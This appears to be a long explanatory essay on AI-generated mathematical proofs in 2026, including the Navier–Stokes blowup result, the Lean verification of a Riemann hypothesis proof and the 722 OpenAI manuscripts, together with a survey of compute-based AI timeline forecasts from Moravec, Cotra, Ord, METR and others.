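The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. With the viscosity set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, and f is any outside force. Δu represents viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion, and the second equation means the fluid doesn't compress. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B state that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth, while C and D state that a flow can break down even though the outside force is smooth.

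In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem, under which a flow can break down when an outside force acts on it. The proof was found by an unreleased model that the company called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In the flow it describes, the fluid starts at rest and its energy remains finite. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the proof does not settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

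#### How the flow breaks down

The flow is a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up. The clearest description is in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, in which Lei and Ren (2026), two mathematicians at Fudan University, rewrote the proof for human readers. In their construction, if s is the time left before the breakdown, the width of the vortex's core shrinks roughly as s^(1/2), the height shrinks as s^((1−δ)/2), and the speed grows as s^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a constant below 1/200.

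When s falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the speed therefore rises about tenfold, and the width and height each shrink to about a tenth. The core's energy is proportional to speed² × width² × height. It changes by a factor of about 100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one tenth, so the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

This vortex does not satisfy the equations with a smooth force, because it leaves an error that grows as the breakdown approaches. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how to cancel the error with pulses, which are rapid oscillations in a ring around the core. A pulse's velocity averages to almost zero, but products of its components don't, just as cos x averages to zero while cos² x averages to one half. These products describe how the pulses transport momentum, and the pulses are chosen so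 that this transport cancels most of the error. Further corrections shrink the error, and once all of them are added, the remaining force is smooth even at the moment of breakdown.

#### Ten thousand agents and some human direction

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read stored web pages and message others in its group. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a case where smoothness breaks down.

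About 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving an easier problem, the breakdown of a fluid without viscosity, as described by the Euler equations. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start.

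The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents wrote all of them, each averaged 13 million, about a thousand times as many as DeepSeek's R1 used on a typical AIME problem. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Compute clearly mattered, but people also chose the problem, divided the work and decided when to concentrate on it. The run does not provide a success rate comparable with pass@k, because the agents were not making independent attempts and OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run.

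#### What the Lean check covers

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Lean verification did not confirm the 166-page paper that OpenAI published alongside the Lean proof, because a model can turn a written argument into a different one that Lean accepts.

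In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who relied on the Lean check alone would have concluded that the written proof was right.

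They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. To control m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the code uses m + 5. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

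Lei and Ren's account is the best evidence that specialists can follow the written argument. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution, although they changed some steps and added a simpler model of the vortex's core. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

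### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes related or alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems after its scores on the company's existing mathematics benchmarks became too high to be informative.

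The claims cover some famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Another manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

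If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be 372 in 4,000, or about 9 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI chose which results to publish. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. If failed attempts also took three hours on average, including them would raise the computing used per family from three hours to about 32.

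Checking has gone more slowly. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the day after publication, because one of the three had a sign error and the other two depended on it. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

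Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University compared some manuscripts to junk text, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other mathematicians' work better than before.

### Yang–Mills, Riemann and the state of checking

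Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. One was a proof in any number of dimensions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region a thin needle can sweep out as it turns. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on the speed of algorithms. OpenAI released the model's output on both for experts to study. The third result concerned the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium problems, which asks whether equations used in particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. The model produced a claimed proof that the theory exists, which is half of the problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

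On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis gives the positions of the zeros of a function that determines how prime numbers are distributed. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without outside force, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports.

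The evidence for these claims at the end of November 2026 differed a good deal:

| Claim | Formal check | Examination by people | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Complete Lean proof | Lei and Ren rewrote the argument | Paper and Lean code differ |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Specialists have read some papers | Most main results lack a Lean proof |
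| Yang–Mills existence | Lean proof of about 1 million lines | Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem | Written proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof of about 17 million lines | Lean specialists and number theorists checked the statement | Nobody can yet explain the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Depends on an unreleased numerical certificate | No check from outside the team reported | Independent verification |

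The Riemann proof has had the most thorough formal check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why the volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library have full confidence in the proof. Experts had already examined the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, which reduces the risk that everyone has relied on the same bug.

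The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills result said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that nobody outside the team had checked the newer Navier–Stokes claim.

The Clay Institute accepts proofs much more slowly than software checks them. Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

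### Does a new proof from known techniques count against interpolation?

In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, did not know about those solutions, and he marks a problem as open when he personally knows of none, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but it was not evidence of new mathematics.

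The Riemann and Navier–Stokes results differ because many specialists had looked for proofs and found none. They are good evidence against interpolation in the statistical sense, at least for this kind of work, because a model that could handle only problems close to ones with known answers would be unlikely to solve either. But success on such problems doesn't show that a model is reliable on new ones, and there were many failures among the 4,000 problems behind the October manuscripts.

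The methodological sense of interpolation is harder to rule out. Lei and Ren connect the Navier–Stokes construction to earlier work on how a background flow amplifies short waves, and on using rapid oscillations to produce a desired average stress. Alpöge and Buckmaster had already constructed breakdowns for fluids without viscosity under a smooth outside force. According to Lei and Ren, OpenAI's proof differs in that the vortex itself limits which oscillations are possible, and the pulses supply the momentum transport that the vortex lacks.

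Mathematicians' remarks on these proofs include some support for each side of the interpolation question, though none of those quoted addresses it in those terms. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who helped formulate the Yang–Mills problem, emphasises how much of the method already existed. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he says that Tadeusz Balaban's methods from the 1980s had no obvious obstacle but were very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He calls the proof a very important milestone, but guesses that the mass gap is far off because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. His assessment is roughly what one would expect if the models mainly extend known methods.

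Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof suggests the opposite. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he says he is not yet an expert in those parts. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to "new ideas in this proof", although nobody has yet explained them fully. Michael Douglas of Harvard says the October manuscripts began a new era and surpass even the Navier–Stokes proof, but he is judging their importance more than the origin of their methods.

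A new combination of known techniques doesn't appear in the training examples, so under the strict definition of "already in" it is some evidence against interpolation. If a proof counted as interpolation whenever all its techniques were familiar, most human proofs would count too. In the small-scale experiments on reasoning models, models sometimes lacked the ability to combine familiar steps before training.

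The other part of that definition, about what the starting model produces within a set number of attempts, matters more for AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries through a long series of scored attempts, each building on earlier ones. Its language model doesn't change during the search, so one could say that every discovery was within the model's reach from the start. Whether to call the result new depends on how much search one allows, as it did for AlphaGo's move 37.

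### What the companies have not disclosed

DeepMind has published AlphaProof's training method, in which reinforcement learning on Lean proofs was central. OpenAI has not published the method for the model behind its 2026 results. In its account of the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI gives the date training began and says it was continuing, but does not describe the base model, the training problems, the amount of compute, or how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

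OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem in the October manuscripts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

It is also unclear whether the model learned from unpublished human work on the same problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout their project on fluid equations and put all their drafts into it. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It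 says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and its result on fluids without viscosity needed no outside force, while theirs did.

This affects whether the result counts as interpolation, as well as who deserves credit. If the training data included drafts of a similar approach, the model had less to work out itself. The role of compute is also uncertain, because a better result could come from pre-training, reinforcement learning, thousands of agents working at once, or the people directing them. As with the ARC-AGI results, outsiders cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning without the base model. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its system failed to solve.

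## Forecasts that take compute as their main input

A compute forecast has three steps. The forecaster estimates how much compute a capability needs, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and reads off the year when they can afford enough. If the requirement is N, the largest amount anyone can use today is A, and that amount grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

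t = log(N/A) / log g

A capability that needs a million times today's compute would arrive in six years if compute grows tenfold a year, or in 8.6 years if it grows fivefold. A tenfold error in the requirement changes the first figure by only one year, so a forecaster can be quite unsure how much compute is needed and still get a usable date. The date depends much more on the growth rate and on the assumption that compute is what the capability lacks.

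### Moravec and the speed of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second (10⁶ × 10 × 100). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

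Moravec extended the trend in computing per dollar and concluded that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were only a few dozen times too slow, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do one person's work.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. By 2022 a graphics card for home computers could do nearly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. One did so several years early. But no machine with general human abilities arrived with the hardware. A fast enough computer can run a program as demanding as the brain, but somebody still has to produce the program. Deep learning produces programs by training, which takes far more computation than running them afterwards.

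### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI). She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she meant AI that would make economic growth about ten times faster. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating compute as the key bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about progress with a measurable quantity.

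Most of her estimates use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the equivalent of one second of human thought. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed the model would need ten times as much because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

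The number of data points needed for training is K · P^α, where P is the model's parameter count and K is a constant. She set α to 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as much data. Her median estimate was about 22 trillion data points.

H, the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for a skill such as running a research programme. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

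10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ = 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

and with a horizon of one year it gives 7 × 10³⁶. Her own medians for this family of estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

She thought training with short horizons would be enough for much useful work, such as customer service and routine programming. Abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, such as learning a difficult new skill efficiently, might require a long horizon.

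Cotra combined three versions of this estimate with three other comparisons to biology and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
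| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems did during evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six anchors were too low. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP in total, while Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 10⁴¹. OpenAI had already used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, which was not transformative, so Cotra moved probability away from the lowest amounts.

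These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve them about every two and a half years, and combined this with projections of computing power per dollar and of how much developers would be willing to spend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Strictly, the model gives the probability that the necessary compute will be attainable by a given year, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe it, and developers would still have to use that compute successfully.

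### The revision of 2022

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, adds that Cotra then put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at about 15 per cent.

Her most important change was to the target. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought a system that could automate most of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster could do it in one. AI research also seemed easier to learn through short-horizon training, because code gives quick feedback and there is plenty of it to learn from.

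She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. She now gave more weight to the feedback loop in which useful AI attracts investment and speeds up the research that improves AI.

Cotra attributed these changes mostly to further thought and conversation and much less to events, so the revision is weak evidence about how well the original model predicted progress. But it shows how much the date depends on what the forecaster counts as success.

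### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that an AI would not use computation the way a brain does, so even exact knowledge of the brain would reveal little about how much an AI needs. That amount, he said, depends on algorithms that nobody has found yet. He counted Moravec's forecast for 2010 among the approach's earlier failures.

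Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors could still limit the range of reasonable dates. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If a search as large as evolution would be enough, the evolution anchor gives a rough upper limit on the compute required, even if better algorithms could do the job with far less. But an upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP is little help in judging whether the technology will arrive in five years or in thirty.

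DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that, for the best use of compute, training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than as its 0.8 power. Developers could therefore train better language models with the same compute, which ought to bring the date closer. But Cotra had fixed the model's size from the brain, so the new rule increased her estimate of the data needed and pushed the date back. Readers objected that more efficient training should not make a forecast later. The contradiction disappears if the forecaster fixes a level of performance instead of a size, but then the brain no longer anchors the forecast.

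Comments on the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raise two further doubts. The Chinchilla result could leave developers short of text, since one estimate put the public supply at 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 22 trillion data points in Cotra's median. Her model also left out deliberate delays. Governments can control chip factories fairly easily because there are few of them and each costs billions of dollars, so the dependence on hardware that makes it possible to forecast AI progress from compute would also let governments slow it.

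### How the inputs turned out

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the Bio Anchors report was right about the importance of scaling and the coming boom in data centres, but that its forecast was about twenty years too late. A 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI improving AI, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. This effect doesn't explain most of the error, because AI had hardly begun to speed up its own development in the early 2020s.

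The assumption about algorithms was much further off than the one about hardware.

| Input | Cotra's assumption, per year | Later estimates, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 to 6 times |

The lower hardware estimate comes from the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, which cites Epoch AI. It is an estimate of chip performance, not price. The other figures come from an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, as reported in *Что будет после AGI* (2026).

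Cotra had little evidence about how quickly algorithms improve. The main study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while nobody could measure progress towards training a transformative model. Her reasoning was sensible, but the slower rate matched later progress in language models less well than the 16-month rate did.

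A rough calculation shows how much this matters. CeSIA puts the growth of compute for the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2010. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and continuing at that rate, developers would reach the two ends of Cotra's range for neural networks in these years:

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
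|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2030 | 2027 |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | 2040 | 2033 |

Even the slower rate gives earlier dates than Cotra's median, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the initial boom. She was probably right that spending growth must slow. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the run in 2027 would cost about 2,300 times as much as GPT-3, and the run in 2033 about three million times as much. The 2027 run is financially possible, but the later ones are not unless chips or algorithms improve faster.

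### How much one game tells a forecaster

Cotra's method assumes that familiar training methods can produce general ability with enough compute. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about a similar question in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. They had been arguing since 2008 about whether AI would improve suddenly, through a few powerful ideas, or gradually, as many people contributed separate pieces.

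In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for sudden progress. Its designers had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player from a simpler system. He had understood Hanson to see such accumulated knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains across many fields. Yudkowsky also noted how quickly this had happened, since only about two years earlier no program had beaten a professional on even terms. He accepted that Go is a closed world that suits self-play, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

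Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than people do, yet these tools together had not come close to general intelligence. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another good tool, with no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

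Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how many such tools general intelligence requires, and a result in one game can't settle that. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi two months later favoured Yudkowsky's view of the method, though each trained network still played only one game. Language models later acquired a wide range of skills from one general method, which also fits his view better than Hanson's. But they learned those skills from an enormous body of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had done without. A forecaster in 2017 who expected self-play alone to spread from Go to everything else would have correctly predicted fast progress but been mistaken about its source.

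### A forecast from Ord's exchange rates

Toby Ord's estimates allow a forecast based on the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, rather than on a comparison with the brain. Each such improvement took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Ord's educated guess is that the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. If a better algorithm doubled the slope of the training curve, as Epoch AI considers possible, the increase needed would fall from six orders of magnitude to three, or a factor of a thousand.

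| Source of the improvement | Increase in compute | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 4.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100 times | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning at Ord's rate | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with twice the slope | 1,000 times | 4.3 | 4.8 |

GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so three such jumps took less than five years. Pre-training compute grew a millionfold in that time, or about 18 times a year. Developers managed this because the first models were so cheap to train. Even if pre-training still worked as well as it did then, fivefold annual growth would produce jumps only a little more than half as often.

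The figure in the row for Ord's rate is uncertain. The range of exchange rates from the Hex experiments gives a wait of 6.7 to 9.2 years at fivefold growth. The figure also assumes that reinforcement learning already accounts for most of the training cost, although in October 2025 Ord still allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase.

Each GPT generation used better algorithms than the last as well as more compute, so the figure of 100 already includes part of the algorithms' contribution. A forecaster who shortened all these waits by counting better algorithms as extra compute would count that part twice, and the dates would be too early.

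### Progress since October 2025

Ord suggested at the end of his October 2025 essay that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, as opposed to more thinking time. If progress since then had depended mainly on reinforcement learning at the rate he estimated, it should have slowed to about a third of its pace under pre-training.

The main public measures show no such slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

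Progress at Anthropic may have been faster. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

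The acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, a reader could see an unchanged trend with one jump, at Mythos. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

These results count against a forecast based only on Ord's exchange rate, but they don't refute the rate itself. During this period, developers may have used the last cheap increase in reinforcement learning and may also have improved pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published the decline in its pre-trained models' perplexity over time and asked other companies to do the same. Figures from several companies would help outsiders see how much progress comes from pre-training.

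#### Why inference compute blurs the comparison

Benchmark scores also rise when a model thinks for longer. By Ord's estimate, making answers ten times as long improves scores as much as 100 times the reinforcement learning. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 100-fold increase takes almost three years, but a developer can lengthen answers as soon as customers or investors will pay for it.

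Two models with the same training could therefore get quite different scores, and a model with poor returns from training could stay on trend for a while because its developer spends more on each answer. A fairer test would compare models at the same inference compute per task, or at least the same cost. The capabilities index doesn't hold either constant.

#### Where METR's time horizons stop

METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people need. To find the horizon, METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

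P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the result is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every three and a half months between the two models, although METR corrected its method between the measurements, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every six and a half months overall.

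In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Too few of the tasks are long enough to show where such a model begins to fail. The time horizons are therefore evidence of fast progress up to early 2026, but they cannot show whether progress has slowed or accelerated since.

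Extending the trend anyway gives dates that depend heavily on its slope. A month of work is about 160 hours, ten times the last measured horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model would reach 160 hours about 13 months after Mythos Preview, in spring 2027. At the older doubling time of about six and a half months, it would take until early 2028. Both calculations assume that hardware, algorithms, data and spending will together keep the horizon doubling at a constant rate, and neither takes compute as an input.

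### What forecasters now expect

The forecasters who expect the fastest change mostly rely on this kind of trend and on AI taking over AI research. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems learn to do their own development and become far more capable than people within a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier pushed his expected dates a few years later, then brought them forward by 11 months.

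Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings leads to fully recursive self-improvement in less than a year, with AI systems developing their successors without human help. In June 2026, Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence in "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. But he has also said that it may need one or two more big breakthroughs, for example in memory or continual learning, and compute growth can't be used to predict when those will come.

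In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than an acceleration. This follows from his view that the cheap increases in reinforcement learning are nearly over. If he is right, the capabilities index should fall below its trend within a year or two, at least for models compared at equal inference cost.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires a system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in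 every mainly non-physical occupation. Cotra's 2022 target, automating most of AI research, could be met much earlier. The institute also thinks its median expert underestimates the pace of progress, because recent benchmark results have exceeded the panel's expectations.

#### Original learning

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that success at a growing list of tasks is good evidence of approaching general intelligence. He argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through a very long and varied search, while people have found few of them so far. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates how much compute a search of that size would take, but Benson-Tilsen questions whether today's developers are searching for the right thing.

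He calls an idea *originary* if the learner forms it for itself rather than copying it. A child mostly works out what a chair is before learning the word, whereas a language model gets the concept from human writing. An originary idea need not be new to the world, since a child's concept of a chair is very common.

Demski thinks development could continue despite this weakness. Companies have switched methods twice when the old ones reached a limit, first to training on human preferences and then to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers can try again after each failure, and a system needs only the skills useful for AI research to speed up the search for the other skills. Even a model that only drew every conclusion implied by existing human knowledge would surpass experts on many questions.

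He also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models on about as much text as a person encounters. They reached roughly the level of GPT-2 by changing the models' design and repeating the data, so some of the models' need for data comes from current methods and may not be fundamental.

As one of his examples, Demski wrote that language models asked to prove a new theorem usually produced a proof with a basic logical error hidden in it. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that the best models can now avoid this. These proofs don't settle Benson-Tilsen's question, because a model can prove something new with concepts it took from human mathematicians. AlphaGo Zero is a better counterexample, since it learned to evaluate Go positions without human games, though people had supplied the rules of the game.

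#### Scarce data

Other sceptics accept that current methods can go much further but expect the supply of data to limit how fast they improve. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that much of what AI researchers and chip-makers know has never been written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months, and the first attempt to learn from it would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces poor material.

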